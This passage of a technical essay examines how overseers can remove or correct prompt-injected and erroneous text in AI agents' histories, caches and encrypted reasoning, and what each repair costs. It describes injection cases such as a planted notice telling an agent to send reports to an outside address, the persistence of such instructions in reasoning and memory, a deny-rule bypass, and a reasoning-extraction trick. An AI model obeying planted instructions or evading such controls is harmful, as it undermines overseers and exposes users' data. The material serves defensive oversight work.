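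Ma and colleagues built a system that lets the developer choose between these two outcomes. In "amortize" mode, the server removes a passage, corrects the positions of the later tokens and deliberately keeps the passage's influence on them. In "forget" mode, it recomputes the later tokens without the passage. The researchers recommend "forget" for redacting sensitive content and for correcting tool errors that could mislead the agent. "Amortize" mode takes less computation and can work well for removing clutter. In a test with eight debugging tasks, dropping old tool output raised the share of successful runs by 14.3 percentage points.

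An overseer who needs to remove a hostile tool result shouldn't rely on `cache_edits`, even if the reports are accurate. The feature selects results by count and age, with no evident way to target a particular one. The hostile text also stays in the request, so the model could probably read it again if a later request left out the deletion instruction.

### When the agent has repeated the instruction

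All of these methods require finding the malicious passage first. Li and colleagues leave that to other software, and they tested removing only one continuous passage at a time. An agent that opened the same malicious page twice would have two copies in its context. The tests also stopped at 32,000 tokens, about a quarter of the history in the median TraceLab step. A longer suffix makes local edits more attractive, but it also gives the passage more text to influence.

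Even full recomputation doesn't remove everything that came from the passage, because it recalculates the keys and values of the later text without changing the words. Suppose the agent reads a false migration notice and writes, "The old search tool has moved, so I'll use the new one from now on." If the harness then deletes the notice and recomputes the suffix, the model will still read that sentence, which will look like the agent's own decision.

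The tool test didn't include this problem. Li and colleagues inserted the malicious files into existing conversations, so the agent hadn't written any of the later text in response to them. In a real session, an agent might act on a malicious instruction for many steps before anyone notices, and every method in the comparison would probably do worse.

Someone would then also have to search the text after the file for repetitions of its content, as part of the full cleanup after an injection. Each repetition must also be erased, and rewriting one in the request breaks the cache from that point on, so a local edit to the original file would save much less computation. Rewinding to before the agent read the file would make the search unnecessary.

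## Correcting an agent by adding a message

Adding a correction is the cheapest repair that keeps the agent's later work, but the old text stays in the context, along with any conclusions the model has already drawn from it. Across experiments, the rate at which one added message changed the model's answer ranged from 0% to 100%. Corrections worked best when they supplied the right value and identified the decision it affected. They failed when summarization had already removed the information the model needed to redo its work.

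### Overriding a stored conclusion

An added message has to outweigh conclusions that the model stored while reading. Li's experiments with outdated order statuses found these conclusions in the keys and values of later tokens. In further tests, Li kept a data field the same but changed one word in the rule that refers to it, so that the opposite action became correct. Copying the later tokens' keys and values from one version of the prompt into the other fully shifted the model's preference to the opposite action, while copying only those of the changed word had no effect.

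Li also planted false conclusions by overwriting the later tokens' stored results with results from a prompt that called for the opposite action. The model followed the planted conclusions even though the text in its context still supported the original action.

If a few tokens hold the conclusion, a server might repair the cache by recomputing only those. In Qwen3-8B, the eight most influential later tokens accounted for 78 percent of the effect, while eight random ones accounted for about 1 percent. But the number of tokens the server had to recompute varied unpredictably; about 4 were enough for Qwen3-8B, while the smaller Qwen3-4B needed more than 64. Li therefore considers this repair unreliable.

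The alternative is an erratum, a single line placed just before the model decides. Li's version starts with the label "[STATE UPDATE]", names the field, gives its new value and adds that "this overrides any earlier value." The table compares the methods on eight tasks, which Qwen3-8B answered without reasoning first.

| Method | Correct decisions | Share of the prompt computed again |
|---|---|---|
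| Old cache, unchanged | 0% | 0% |
| New keys and values for the field only | 0% | 0.6% |
| Recomputing the tokens whose stored results changed most | 13% | 14.5% |
| Erratum | 100% | 12.0% |
| Erratum and new keys and values for the field | 100% | 12.6% |
| Processing the whole prompt again | 100% | 100% |

Eight successes in eight tasks are consistent with a true success rate as low as 63 percent. The 12 percent overhead looks high only because the prompts were short. One prompt was about 960 tokens long, so 12 percent of it is little more than 100 tokens, which would be negligible in a long agent session.

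In a separate test, Li served many requests that shared an 8,000-token policy with one changing field. When errata gave the field's new value, 98.5 percent of prefix cache lookups succeeded. Writing the new value into the policy itself reduced that to 1 percent, and under load the slowest tenth of responses took at least 53 times as long to start.

The erratum clearly failed in one case, a real retail policy where the outdated field lay deep in the text and its new value reversed the correct action. The server also had to update the field's keys and values, which a commercial provider's customers can't do.

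Errata can also pile up. In Li's 28-turn test, a field switched back and forth every turn, and each change added another erratum. Keeping the old cache worked about as well as recomputing the whole text each time, and the gap between the two didn't grow. But even with everything recomputed, the models decided correctly only 52 to 82 percent of the time. Li didn't test the same decisions without the accumulated errata, so it's unclear whether the errata caused the errors.

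### Connecting the correction to the question

A model can fail to use an accurate correction. In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, Shepard (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B a 6,000-token text containing one outdated fact, along with a sentence correcting it. Each question required combining the corrected fact with another fact. Shepard kept 228 questions that the model answered correctly from an updated text and incorrectly from the outdated one, then varied the wording of the correction.

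| Form of the correction | How often the model used it |
|---|---|
| A realistic sentence in the style of the text | 34% |
| The new fact alone | 44% |
| A labeled value that doesn't mention the question | 11% |
| A sentence that names the question and answers it | 93% |

Li, by contrast, found that simply restating the new value worked about as well as an explicit override. The tasks probably explain the difference. Li's rules mentioned the new value directly, as in "if the account is suspended, escalate", so the model could easily match the correction to the rule. Shepard's questions required the model to work out how the correction affected the answer.

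A model is also less likely to use a correction when the context contains many corrections to other facts. When Shepard surrounded the relevant update with 511 updates to other facts, the model used it only 9 percent of the time. The same amount of text without revisions did much less harm, which suggests that competing revisions are a bigger problem than length. Selecting the updates most relevant to the question raised the rate to 24 percent.

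The most effective wording is also dangerous. When a message named the question but gave a false answer, the model adopted it 88 percent of the time, evidently without checking it against the text. An overseer's mistaken correction could therefore do as much harm as a correct one does good, and an attacker who can add text to the history could use the same wording.

### Why telling the model to ignore something works less well

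In the KVEraser tests, 38 of 100 attacks still succeeded when Qwen3-8B was told to disregard the malicious file. The same model followed Li's errata in all eight tasks, so a difference between models can't explain the different results.

One likely reason is that an erratum supplies a replacement. An instruction to ignore a passage tells the model what not to use, but the model must still find the right answer among stored results that the passage has already influenced. Li's comparison of wordings also suggests this. Telling the model to disregard its earlier conclusion and re-evaluate lowered the success rate to 81 percent, from nearly 100 percent for plainer versions. In the planning-grid experiment, a note also clearly helped only when it gave the correct value.

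A correction's prominence may matter less than it seems. Li's label and override wording added almost nothing once the new value was there, and Shepard's labeled value did worst of all. A model can easily overlook a visible warning that has no clear connection to its next decision.

The experiments also differ in the kind of old text being corrected. An outdated order status is wrong, but it contains no instructions about how to treat later messages. Some of the malicious files contained text presented as overriding the list of tools, so the instruction to ignore those files conflicted with the text inside them. None of these experiments isolates the effect of this difference. A direct test would add the name of the correct tool to the same 100 cases and measure how many attacks still succeeded.

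Even if that worked, it would help only where there is a correct value to supply. An overseer can replace a wrong tool name with the correct one, but a planted command to send customer records to an outside address has no correct version. The overseer can only forbid the action, and may have to anticipate every later step at which the command could affect the agent.

### Conclusions the agent has written down

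A conclusion can also survive as ordinary text, such as a line in the agent's plan. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Positions Are Not Facts* with short histories, each containing a rule for converting delivery zones to routes, an old zone, and a note recording the resulting route. An update then changed the zone, and the model had to name the new route.

Llama-3.1-70B answered 18 of 50 questions correctly when the note contained the old route, and 49 when a neutral note replaced that note. The update was the same in both cases, so the old route must have interfered with it. Hiding the old zone from the model's attention raised the score from 18 to 46, and hiding the old route as well raised it to 50. The much smaller Llama-3.2-3B also did worse when the note contained the old route, but the other six models answered every question correctly with either note.

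Newer models can still fail to apply corrections in longer histories. Zhou and colleagues gave two models between 39,000 and 80,000 tokens of facts, in which later entries replaced earlier ones. Qwen3.8-27B answered 90 percent of the questions correctly and completely, while Gemma 4 26B-A4B answered 30 percent. Of Gemma's 197 wrong answers, 176 gave an outdated value. Deleting the outdated entries and recomputing the rest raised Qwen's score to 95 percent and Gemma's to 71 percent, so for a model like Gemma, adding corrections to a long history works much less well than removing what they replace.

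Deleting outdated facts removes information about the earlier state, which adding a correction preserves. In another experiment, updates changed links in a chain of facts, such as who created a character and which company employs that person. Deleting the old facts raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on questions about the current state from 82 to 93 percent, but lowered its accuracy on questions about the earlier state from 97 to 41 percent. The planning-grid experiment suggested that an agent needs this earlier information to undo its own mistakes.

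### When a summary drops the evidence

Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, tested corrections that identify where an error is without giving the right answer. In one problem, a customer buys 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2, and a false note lists the subtotal for the pens as $27. The model therefore reports a total of $55 instead of $46. In the correction, the model is told that the pen subtotal is wrong and asked to recheck it.

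When the whole conversation stayed in context, such corrections often worked. Llama-3.1-8B recovered the right total in 79 percent of trials after one further turn that used the wrong figure, and in 50 percent after eight. A vague message that something was wrong worked in 42 percent of trials after one turn and 4 percent after eight. Placing unrelated text after the error didn't make corrections less effective, and vague ones became more effective. An error therefore seems to get harder to correct as later work builds on it, however far back it is in the history. Each figure comes from only 24 trials, and the results for two and four turns don't form a smooth trend.

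But the same correction never worked when a new session received only a short summary that kept the $55 total and omitted the prices and quantities. This was true of both Llama-3.1-8B and xAI's far more capable Grok 4.3, because neither had the figures needed to recalculate. Summaries of similar length that kept the prices and quantities but omitted the total led to the right answer at least 99 percent of the time.

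The wrong total was also worse than no information. Llama-3.1-8B and Grok 4.3 both declined to answer when given an empty summary. When given the $55 total, Llama-3.1-8B stated a wrong total in 17 percent of trials and Grok 4.3 in 57 percent. Four OpenAI and Anthropic models declined in both cases when they could answer freely. But when the output format required a number, as many tool calls do, they repeated the wrong total they had been given in 72 to 100 percent of trials.

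Supplying the correct total fixed the problem for Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted the total in only 22 percent of trials and otherwise declined to answer. A cautious model may refuse a true correction if nothing else in its context supports it.

Kwon wrote these summaries from a template, so they show what can go wrong in a compaction but not how often it does. The correction worked more often with a standard summarizing tool, succeeding 38 percent of the time when Llama-3.1-8B wrote the summary and 88 percent when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. Stronger models evidently tend to keep the important figures, at least in conversations this short.

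Repeated summaries are riskier. Kwon had models keep a running total over eight purchases, with a 200-character summary after each one and an error in the first. On average, at least seven of the eight totals were wrong, and a correction at the end never worked. Summaries that listed the individual purchases also failed by the eighth, because the list no longer fit. Real compactions allow far more space but still require choosing what to keep. It is therefore safer to correct an error before a compaction, while the model can still see the evidence.

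### Notes that only grow

Agents also correct themselves by adding text. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) examines an agent's working files from seven runs of a benchmark made up of games whose rules the agent had to discover by playing. The agent recorded what it learned in Python scripts and text notes. It often replaced its scripts but never removed a claim from its notes.

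In one game, the agent first wrote in its notes that the player occupied two cells. Under the heading "KEY MECHANIC CORRECTION", it later wrote that this was wrong and that the player occupied one cell. Eighty actions later, it added a "MAJOR REVISION" that restored the two-cell description, which was correct. Both descriptions stayed in the file, 65 lines apart, with no mark to show which one the agent had withdrawn. In two of the runs of another game, the agent added a correction but left the false sentence above it.

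The discount on cached text doesn't directly explain this habit. The notes were files on disk, so the agent could have rewritten them without changing the history it had already sent. The contradictions also did no obvious damage, since the run with the mistaken correction cleared all 183 levels in the benchmark. Wu and colleagues say the agent coped because it had a log of every action and result, which it could search whenever its notes disagreed. That log served the same purpose as the prices and quantities in Kwon's summaries.

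A more harmful kind of error was a claim that was true on one level and false on the next. In a game with mirrored controls, the correct direction reversed between levels. In one run, the agent corrected the direction, carried the corrected value into the next level, and found that it was wrong again. In two others, the agent changed its scripts so that it had to supply the direction each time, and it recovered within a few actions. In all three runs, the agent recorded each reversal in its notes as a new fact, but never noted that the direction needed checking on every level. If a corrected value might change again, the correction should therefore include how long the value will hold.

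### A wrong file path, noticed twenty steps later

Suppose a coding agent has to raise a service's timeout from 30 to 60 seconds. At step 10 it reads an outdated guide and concludes that the service reads its settings from `config/settings.yaml`, when the real file is `deploy/settings.yaml`. Over the next 20 steps, it edits the wrong file, writes a test that loads the same file, and adds "Timeout raised to 60 seconds, test passes" to its plan before someone notices the mistake.

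With 10,000 tokens of instructions and 1,000 per step, the history is now 40,000 tokens long, and half of it comes after the guide. The table shows what each repair would cost on Claude Fable 5.2 and what it would leave in the context.

| Repair | Extra cost | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Add "Something is wrong with the settings, please check" | 0.1 cents | The wrong path, and a passing test that seems to confirm it |
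| Add "`config/settings.yaml` is the wrong file" | 0.1 cents | A guide that still points there, and no mention of the right file |
| Add a full correction | 0.1 cents | The old text, with a later message that contradicts it |
| Change the path in the stored copy of the guide | 20 cents | Later mentions of the old path, and the claim that the timeout is fixed |
| Rewind to before step 10 | About 48 cents if the agent repeats all 20 steps | The edited file and faulty test on disk, with no record of them in the history |

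The estimate for rewinding assumes that the agent writes 200 tokens per step. Someone would also have to add a warning about the guide, or the agent would probably read the guide and repeat the mistake.

The line in the plan is the easiest to miss because it doesn't mention either path. Searching the history for the wrong path wouldn't find it, and a message that corrected only the path wouldn't contradict it. Like the old route in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, it is a conclusion whose basis no longer holds. An agent that relied on it might accept the new path and still consider the job finished.

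A full correction could read: "The service reads `deploy/settings.yaml`, where the timeout is still 30 seconds. Change it there, undo your edit to `config/settings.yaml`, and make the new test load the deploy file." This message gives the right value, contradicts the claim in the plan, and identifies which earlier actions the agent needs to repair. The old steps remain in the history, so the agent can look up what it changed.

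The person should send this message before the next compaction, because a summary written without it might keep only "Timeout raised, test passes" and drop both paths. The agent could still recover by inspecting the files, which Kwon's models couldn't do, but it would need a reason to look. Once the agent has made the repairs, the instructions for the next summary should name the correct file and ask the model to leave out the wrong path and the earlier claim that the work was done.

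## Removing injected text when the model's reasoning is tied to the history

On August 31, 2026, Anthropic began restricting edits to an agent's history for a reason unrelated to caching. On several Claude models, the server now accepts the model's earlier reasoning only if everything before it is unchanged. A developer who deletes an injected instruction therefore also loses the reasoning that came after it. This is often the right result when removing an injection, because the later reasoning may repeat the instruction and the developer can't read it to check.

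### How the check works

Claude models reason before they answer and between tool calls. As Anthropic's *Thinking* explains, each thinking block contains an encrypted copy of this reasoning. When the harness sends the block back, the server decrypts the copy and returns the reasoning to the model's context.

Under the new rule, which Anthropic calls preserved thinking, the server compares the instructions, tool definitions and messages that precede each block with those present when the model wrote it. If anything differs, that block and every block after it fail the check, and the server rejects the whole request with the message "The block is bound to a different conversation."

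Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* warns that resending the same request won't help. The developer has to remove the failing blocks from the history or turn on a setting that makes the server drop them. Either way, the model continues without that reasoning.

According to Anthropic's customer notice *Preserved thinking*, the rule applies to all API accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026.

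Anthropic says the rule is meant to prevent distillation, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its output. The reasoning is a main target, so Anthropic encrypts it. Before the rule, someone could get around the encryption by altering earlier messages to make Claude reveal its reasoning in readable form. Anthropic describes distillation campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts, and it applied the rule to new accounts first because it sees the most abuse there.

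The notice mentions caching only as an additional benefit, since unchanged histories let the server reuse its cache more often. This reason not to edit would therefore remain even if cached and fresh tokens cost the same. A harness that waits until the cache has expired to delete old text avoids the reprocessing charge, but the later thinking blocks still fail the check.

Anthropic acknowledges that developers also edit histories for legitimate reasons. A harness can trigger the error by deleting a temporary reminder, rebuilding its list of tools, or summarizing old turns while keeping recent ones word for word. Anthropic advises developers to keep the history append-only and leave any trimming to Anthropic's server. The OpenClaw harness, for example, keeps even blank messages exactly as they were if they carry a provider's signature, so that later reasoning still follows the same text, according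 to its documentation.

### What the later reasoning may carry forward

An injected instruction can outlast its original text if the agent repeats it in a message, saves it to a file, or adopts it in its reasoning. Newer Claude models keep their reasoning from one turn to the next, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models include earlier turns' reasoning by default, so reasoning influenced by an injection can now stay in the context for the rest of a session.

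Suppose a web page contains a planted notice that all test reports must go to an outside address. After reading it, the agent might reason, "Reports for this project go to the outside address, so I'll send mine there when the tests pass." If the developer deletes only the web page from the context, the agent will still read that sentence as its own earlier conclusion.

Anthropic and OpenAI give no figures for how often this happens, but experiments with other kinds of leftover text suggest it would matter. In the delivery-zone test by Zhou and colleagues, a note with an outdated conclusion often misled Llama-3.1-70B even after a correct update, and a thinking block can hold the same kind of note. The KVEraser tests found that the stored computation for later text can also preserve an injection's influence. An ordinary removal makes the server redo that computation, but it doesn't change the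 words in a thinking block.

An injection can last even longer in a file. The game-playing agent that Wu and colleagues studied never removed a claim from its text notes, so a claim planted in notes like these could easily stay there for the whole run. If the agent saves the claim to a memory file, later sessions will read it too, and editing the first session's history won't prevent that.

Developers can't search the full reasoning for traces of an injection. Anthropic provides at most a summary written by a different model, and on its newest models the summary is off by default. Even if the summary shows no trace of the injection, the full reasoning may still contain one. Asking the agent to repeat its reasoning in an answer may not work either, because the server can refuse such requests as attempts to extract the reasoning.

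Anthropic's technical guide *Preserved thinking*, which has the same title as the company's notice, says developers who remove secrets, personal data or injected text should "also remove every thinking block after the first place they appear." Developers can't keep the harmless blocks, even if they can identify them, because a missing block invalidates the ones that follow it.

The agent loses useful reasoning this way. It may no longer have its reasons for rejecting an approach, as happened with Claude Code during the 2026 bug, and Anthropic warns that dropping thinking blocks can significantly increase output tokens. The lost reasoning may also include a decision to ignore the planted notice, in which case the model will have to recognize the injection again if it reopens the page.

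For a confirmed injection, that loss is usually acceptable. The agent's visible messages, tool calls and results remain, and the coding agents tested by Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues rarely did worse after losing reasoning or tool output. The developer can also add a short note at the end of the history, listing the decisions that still hold and warning the agent about the page. Someone should check those decisions against the files first, since the injection may have influenced them.

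### When deletion leaves the reasoning in place

Where Anthropic's check applies, a developer who deletes a hostile page but leaves in the later reasoning will get an error, or the server will drop the reasoning. The check doesn't make the developer delete the page itself, and it doesn't cover other edits, accounts or providers.

| System | Edit | What happens to the later reasoning |
|---|---|---|
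| Anthropic, accounts under the rule | The developer deletes or changes earlier text | The request fails, or the server drops the reasoning |
| Anthropic, older accounts on models before Fable 5.2 | The developer deletes or changes earlier text | It probably stays |
| Anthropic, context editing | The server clears an old tool result | It stays |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 and later | The developer rewrites a tool result | The server drops it |
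| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 and later | The developer deletes whole items | It can stay |
| Google, Gemini 3 | The developer changes earlier text | It probably stays |

The context-editing feature described earlier avoids the error because, according to Anthropic, clearing content on the server never invalidates thinking blocks. This is convenient for clearing an old log file, but if the cleared result is a hostile page, the conclusions the model drew from that page remain in its context.

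OpenAI's rule is also a new safeguard against distillation, and the June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Reasoning models* didn't include it. From GPT-6.2 on, the server drops reasoning if someone has inserted or edited content before it, and reports the reason as `prefix_mismatch`. But OpenAI says that deleting whole items doesn't by itself cause the server to drop reasoning.

When a developer cleans up an injection, replacing the hostile page's text with a placeholder automatically removes the model's later reasoning. Deleting the entire tool result, along with the call that produced it, looks more thorough but can leave that reasoning in place, so the developer has to delete it too. On models that support it, the `current_turn` setting excludes reasoning from earlier turns, but it doesn't help if the agent read the injection during the current turn.

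Google has looser checks on the encrypted signatures that Gemini 3 models attach to their tool calls. According to Google's *Thought signatures*, the server rejects a request if a required signature is missing from the current turn, but it doesn't validate earlier turns, so developers can leave out the signatures from those turns. Google also doesn't document any check that the surrounding text is unchanged. For the current turn, Google offers a dummy signature for tool calls that its model didn't generate. Developers could probably also use the dummy to replace a suspect signature, although Google doesn't describe that use.

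Switching models hides reasoning but doesn't remove it. Claude Opus 5.5 can't read Fable 5.1's thinking blocks, so the server leaves them out of the request. If the conversation returns to Fable 5.1, the model reads them again.

Investigators can have the opposite problem of losing reasoning they need. If a request containing Fable 5.2's thinking blocks comes from an account with no link to the original one, the server silently leaves those blocks out. A security team that replays the session from an unlinked account will see the agent act without its earlier reasoning, and might wrongly conclude that the injection had no lasting effect.

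### A full cleanup

The harness should first hold the agent's next request and stop any tools still running. It should also save the original history as evidence and so the investigator can trace what the agent did.

Next, someone has to find where the injected text first appeared. That may be earlier than the page where it was noticed, since a search result can quote a page before the agent opens it. The position determines how much reasoning must be removed. If the harness compacted the history after the injection, the original text may remain only in the saved copy.

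The investigator then looks for anything that the agent derived from the injection.

| Where to look | What to look for | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and plans | The instruction in other words, often as the agent's own decision | Delete or rewrite it |
| Tool calls | Addresses, commands or file names that came from the injected text | Keep an accurate record and undo the effects |
| Thinking blocks | Nothing, because the full text is encrypted | Remove every block after the first appearance |
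| Summaries | The instruction presented as a requirement of the project | Write a new summary from clean text |
| Files and memory | Saved notes, changed settings, scheduled jobs | Correct or delete them outside the context |

A script that strips thinking blocks can easily miss some of them. Anthropic's server sometimes returns encrypted reasoning in a separate block type, `redacted_thinking`. Some models also write short progress updates for the user between tool calls, which arrive as thinking blocks. The user sees only a summary of each update, but the model later reads the full version.

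Stripping the blocks is also safer than having the server drop them, because every later request has to include the setting that drops them, and the suspect reasoning stays in the stored history. If someone restored the original text from a backup, the old blocks would presumably pass the check again.

After tracing the injection, the overseer can choose among four repairs.

Adding a warning at the end of the history leaves everything before it unchanged, so all the reasoning remains usable. But the injected instruction and anything the agent concluded from it also remain. In the KVEraser tests, a similar warning failed to stop more than a third of the attacks. Adding a warning is a reasonable first response to a suspected attack, but a weak response to a confirmed one if the agent can still send messages or change files.

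Removing the injected text makes sense when the later work is valuable and the investigator can trace what came from the injection. It requires the most care, because one missed sentence can leave the injected instruction in the context.

Rewinding to before the injection is more reliable because it discards every later message and thinking block at once. Earlier reasoning still passes the check, since nothing before it has changed. The overseer still has to inspect files and memory, because rewinding the context doesn't restore them.

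A new session is the best choice if nobody can tell where the injection began, or if it came so early that a rewind would preserve almost none of the work. A person can write a short description of the task and the verified results so far for the new session. The memory files must not contain the injected instruction when the session starts, or the agent may read it again.

Whichever repair the overseer chooses, the harness should block the original source or supply a clean copy. After a removal, Anthropic's and OpenAI's API responses list the reasoning the server dropped, which can reveal blocks that a cleanup script missed.

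### The cost of cleaning a 150,000-token history

Suppose an agent has a history of 150,000 tokens, and an injected passage of 1,000 tokens starts at token 30,000. The suffix is then

S = 150,000 − 30,000 − 1,000 = 119,000 tokens.

With a warm cache, removing the passage costs (1 − c)·S more than leaving it alone. In units of one fresh input token, that is

0.9 × 119,000 = 107,100 at c = 0.1, and

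0.975 × 119,000 = 116,025 at c = 0.025.

An ordinary turn reads all 150,000 tokens from the cache, which costs 15,000 units at c = 0.1 and 3,750 at c = 0.025. The removal costs as much as about 7 ordinary turns at the higher cache price and about 31 at the lower one, mostly because the ordinary turn gets cheaper, while the removal itself costs only 8 percent more.

The next table converts this to dollars at the late-2026 list prices given earlier. It includes the surcharge for writing the suffix back to the short-lived cache, which raises the number of equivalent turns.

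| Model | Reading the history from the cache | Extra cost of the removal | Equivalent ordinary turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 3 cents | $1.17 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 cents | 57 cents | 19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 cents | $1.37 | 9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.5 cents | 29 cents | 19 |

Removing the thinking blocks doesn't break any more of the cache, because they all come after the injection, and it makes the next request cheaper. If 20,000 tokens of the suffix are reasoning, stripping them on Fable 5.2 reduces the extra cost from $1.17 to $0.97. But output tokens cost four times as much as cache writes on that model, so the saving disappears if the agent writes 5,000 tokens of new reasoning to replace them. If it has to write all 20,000 again, the extra cost rises to $1.77.

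The rewind itself costs only 0.6 cents, because the server reads the first 30,000 tokens from the cache. But redoing all 119 steps would cost about $4.26 if the agent added 1,000 tokens per step and wrote 200 of them itself. Rewinding is cheaper than the $1.17 removal only if the agent can finish the same work in about 40 steps, which is possible if the injection sent it in the wrong direction.

For a single incident, these amounts are far smaller than the cost of an engineer spending an hour tracing the injection, or of a leak of customer records. If the investigation takes longer than five minutes, Anthropic's short-lived cache expires, and the next request on Fable 5.2 will cost about $1.50 whether or not anyone has edited the history.

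### Removing text at every suspicion

Automatic cleaning could add substantial unnecessary cost, because most alarms may be false. If a detector checks 100 tool results in a session and wrongly flags 1 percent of them, it would cause an average of one unnecessary removal per session. At $1.17 per removal, that would add 12 percent to the $9.70 average cost of a TraceLab session. A false-alarm rate of 5 percent would add 60 percent.

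Those estimates assume that 119,000 tokens follow the flagged text every time. If the detector responds after only 5,000 tokens, each removal costs about 5 cents on Fable 5.2. Faster detection also limits the loss of reasoning, which is probably more serious than the expense. Every false alarm removes all the reasoning after the flagged text, so an agent with a slow and oversensitive detector could repeatedly lose the record of why it was doing its work.

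Checking a tool result before the model reads it avoids both problems. The text isn't in the cache yet, and no reasoning follows it, so the harness can withhold the result or pass on a cleaned version without changing anything earlier. Anthropic also advises developers to send untrusted files only as tool results, which gives the harness a clear place to run this check.

Some injections will get past it. When a detector later flags text the model has already read, the harness can block risky tool calls and add a warning while a person or a second program checks. If the check confirms an injection, the harness can remove the text and the reasoning after it. If the alarm was false, the agent still has its reasoning, and the harness can add a message withdrawing the warning.

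## Claude Code: what an overseer can change during a session, and at what cost

A person supervising Claude Code can stop it, block an action, send it a message or rewind it immediately, without losing the discount on cached text. But some changes near the start of its context make the server reprocess the whole history, and others have no effect until the session restarts or compacts. The rewind menu has no option to delete one passage and keep what follows it.

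### What each change does

Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* describes each request as having three layers. The system prompt comes first and contains the core instructions and tool definitions. The project context comes next and includes CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that developers write for the agent. The conversation comes last.

The cost of removing a tool depends on a feature called tool search, which is on by default for supported models. With tool search, the model looks up many of its tools as it needs them, and Claude Code adds their definitions to the end of the conversation. Without it, all the definitions load at the start of the request.

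| Change | When it takes effect | Does it break the cache? | What stays in the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| New message | Next request | No | Everything |
| Stricter permission mode | At once | No | Everything |
| Deny rule for certain commands | Next tool call | No | Everything |
| Deny rule for a whole tool, tool search on | Next tool call | No | Everything, including any definition already loaded |
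| Rewind | Next request | No | Only what came before the chosen prompt |
| Deny rule for a whole tool, tool search off | Next tool call | Yes, all of it | Everything except the tool's definition |
| Different model | Next request | Yes, all of it | All the text, but perhaps not the earlier reasoning |
| Compaction | Next request | Yes, after the system prompt | A summary of the conversation |
| Edit to CLAUDE.md | After a restart, a `/clear` or a compaction | Not before then | The old instructions, until then |
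| New system prompt text for a resumed session | After a compaction, or in a new conversation | Not before then | The old system prompt, until then |
| Plugin reload that needs a full re-read | Only if the user forces it | Yes, if forced | The conversation |

### Stopping the agent and blocking its actions

Pressing Escape interrupts the model in the middle of a response. The permission mode determines which actions need a person's approval, so someone who has been letting the agent edit files freely can switch modes and review each edit from then on. Neither interrupting the model nor switching modes changes the earlier text. With the `opusplan` setting, however, entering or leaving plan mode also switches the model, because the setting uses different models for planning and for carrying out the plan.

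A deny rule blocks particular actions. For example, `Bash(git push *)` makes Claude Code refuse commands that begin with `git push`. Anthropic points out that Claude Code enforces these rules, not the model. An injected instruction therefore can't cancel them by persuading the model. A new rule applies from the next tool call, even in the middle of a turn. Before version 2.1.234, a new rule took effect only after the turn ended, by which time an agent could have made many more calls.

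According to Anthropic, Claude Code reloads its settings files during a session, including managed settings, which an organization's administrators control and users can't override. A security team can therefore add the rule remotely and block a command in sessions that are already running.

A serious weakness of deny rules is that they match a command's text rather than its effect. The rule above misses `git -C . push`, which has the same effect as the command it blocks. Anthropic warns that such a rule isn't a security boundary. For restrictions that must hold, it recommends a sandbox or a hook, which is a script that inspects each command before it runs.

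When Claude Code asks for approval, a person can refuse and add a comment. The agent receives the comment as the reason for the refusal and continues working, whereas a refusal without a comment normally stops the turn. This is a good moment for a correction because the comment is already tied to a particular decision, and in Shepard's experiments, models used corrections most often when the wording named the question they affected.

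Blocking a whole tool is just as fast, but with tool search on, the tool's definition stays in the context if the model has already received it. This usually doesn't matter, but if the definition contains an injected instruction, blocking the tool stops calls to it without removing the instruction, which could still affect how the agent uses its other tools.

### Rewinding in practice

Claude Code saves a checkpoint of the code before each user prompt. Anthropic describes a menu that lists these prompts and lets the user restore the conversation, the files or both. When the user restores the conversation, the selected prompt reappears in the input field for editing. If that prompt caused the problem, the user can rewrite it there, and the old wording is no longer in the context.

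The menu doesn't list the steps between prompts, so a rewind can discard useful work. The median TraceLab session has only one user prompt, so an overseer could rewind only to the beginning, even if the agent worked well for 14 steps and read a hostile page on the fifteenth.

Restoring the files can also miss some changes. Claude Code tracks changes made with its own editing tools but not those made by shell commands, so it can't undo a script's changes to a folder. It also usually doesn't undo edits by subagents, the separate agents that the main one starts for part of a task. Someone who rewinds after an injection should compare the files with a version-control record.

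Restoring only the files leaves a history that still describes the undone edits. In the AppWorld experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues, agents completed fewer tasks when the history didn't match the state of the database. Claude Code adds a notice when a user changes a file the agent has read, and it may also do so after a restore, but a message explaining what was undone would be safer.

The option closest to removal is "Summarize from here", which replaces everything from the chosen prompt onward with a summary and leaves the earlier conversation unchanged. As with any compaction, the user can add instructions, but a model still has to read the hostile text to write the summary. The original messages also stay in the session transcript, and Anthropic says Claude can still refer to them for details. This is useful after a long debugging session, but after an attack it means Claude could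 read the hostile text again.

Claude Code deletes some old content automatically. When a request would exceed the limits on images and PDFs, it drops a batch of the oldest ones, and the server then reprocesses the conversation from the first affected message.

### Changes that require a full re-read

Each model has its own cache, so the first request after switching models gets no caching discount, even though the text is the same. The median TraceLab step has 119,000 tokens of history. At the price of a short-lived cache write, switching with that much history costs about 60 cents from Claude Fable 5.2 to Opus 5.5 and $1.19 from Opus to Fable. Staying on either model would cost 2.4 cents for the same text. After a switch from Fable to Opus, Opus also has to continue without Fable's earlier reasoning.

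Denying a tool that was loaded upfront breaks the cache, which costs about as much as switching to the current model from another one would. Lifting the denial later breaks the cache again. If the only concern is that the agent might misuse the tool, a permission prompt or a rule for particular commands avoids both breaks.

Claude Code asks the user to confirm a model switch while the cache is warm, but it makes some switches itself. On several recent models, a safety classifier checks requests. When it flags certain kinds of request, Claude Code reruns the request on another model and continues the session there. According to Anthropic, this loses the cached text just as an ordinary model switch does. Anthropic has accepted the expense of a full re-read as part of this safety measure.

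### Instructions that take effect later

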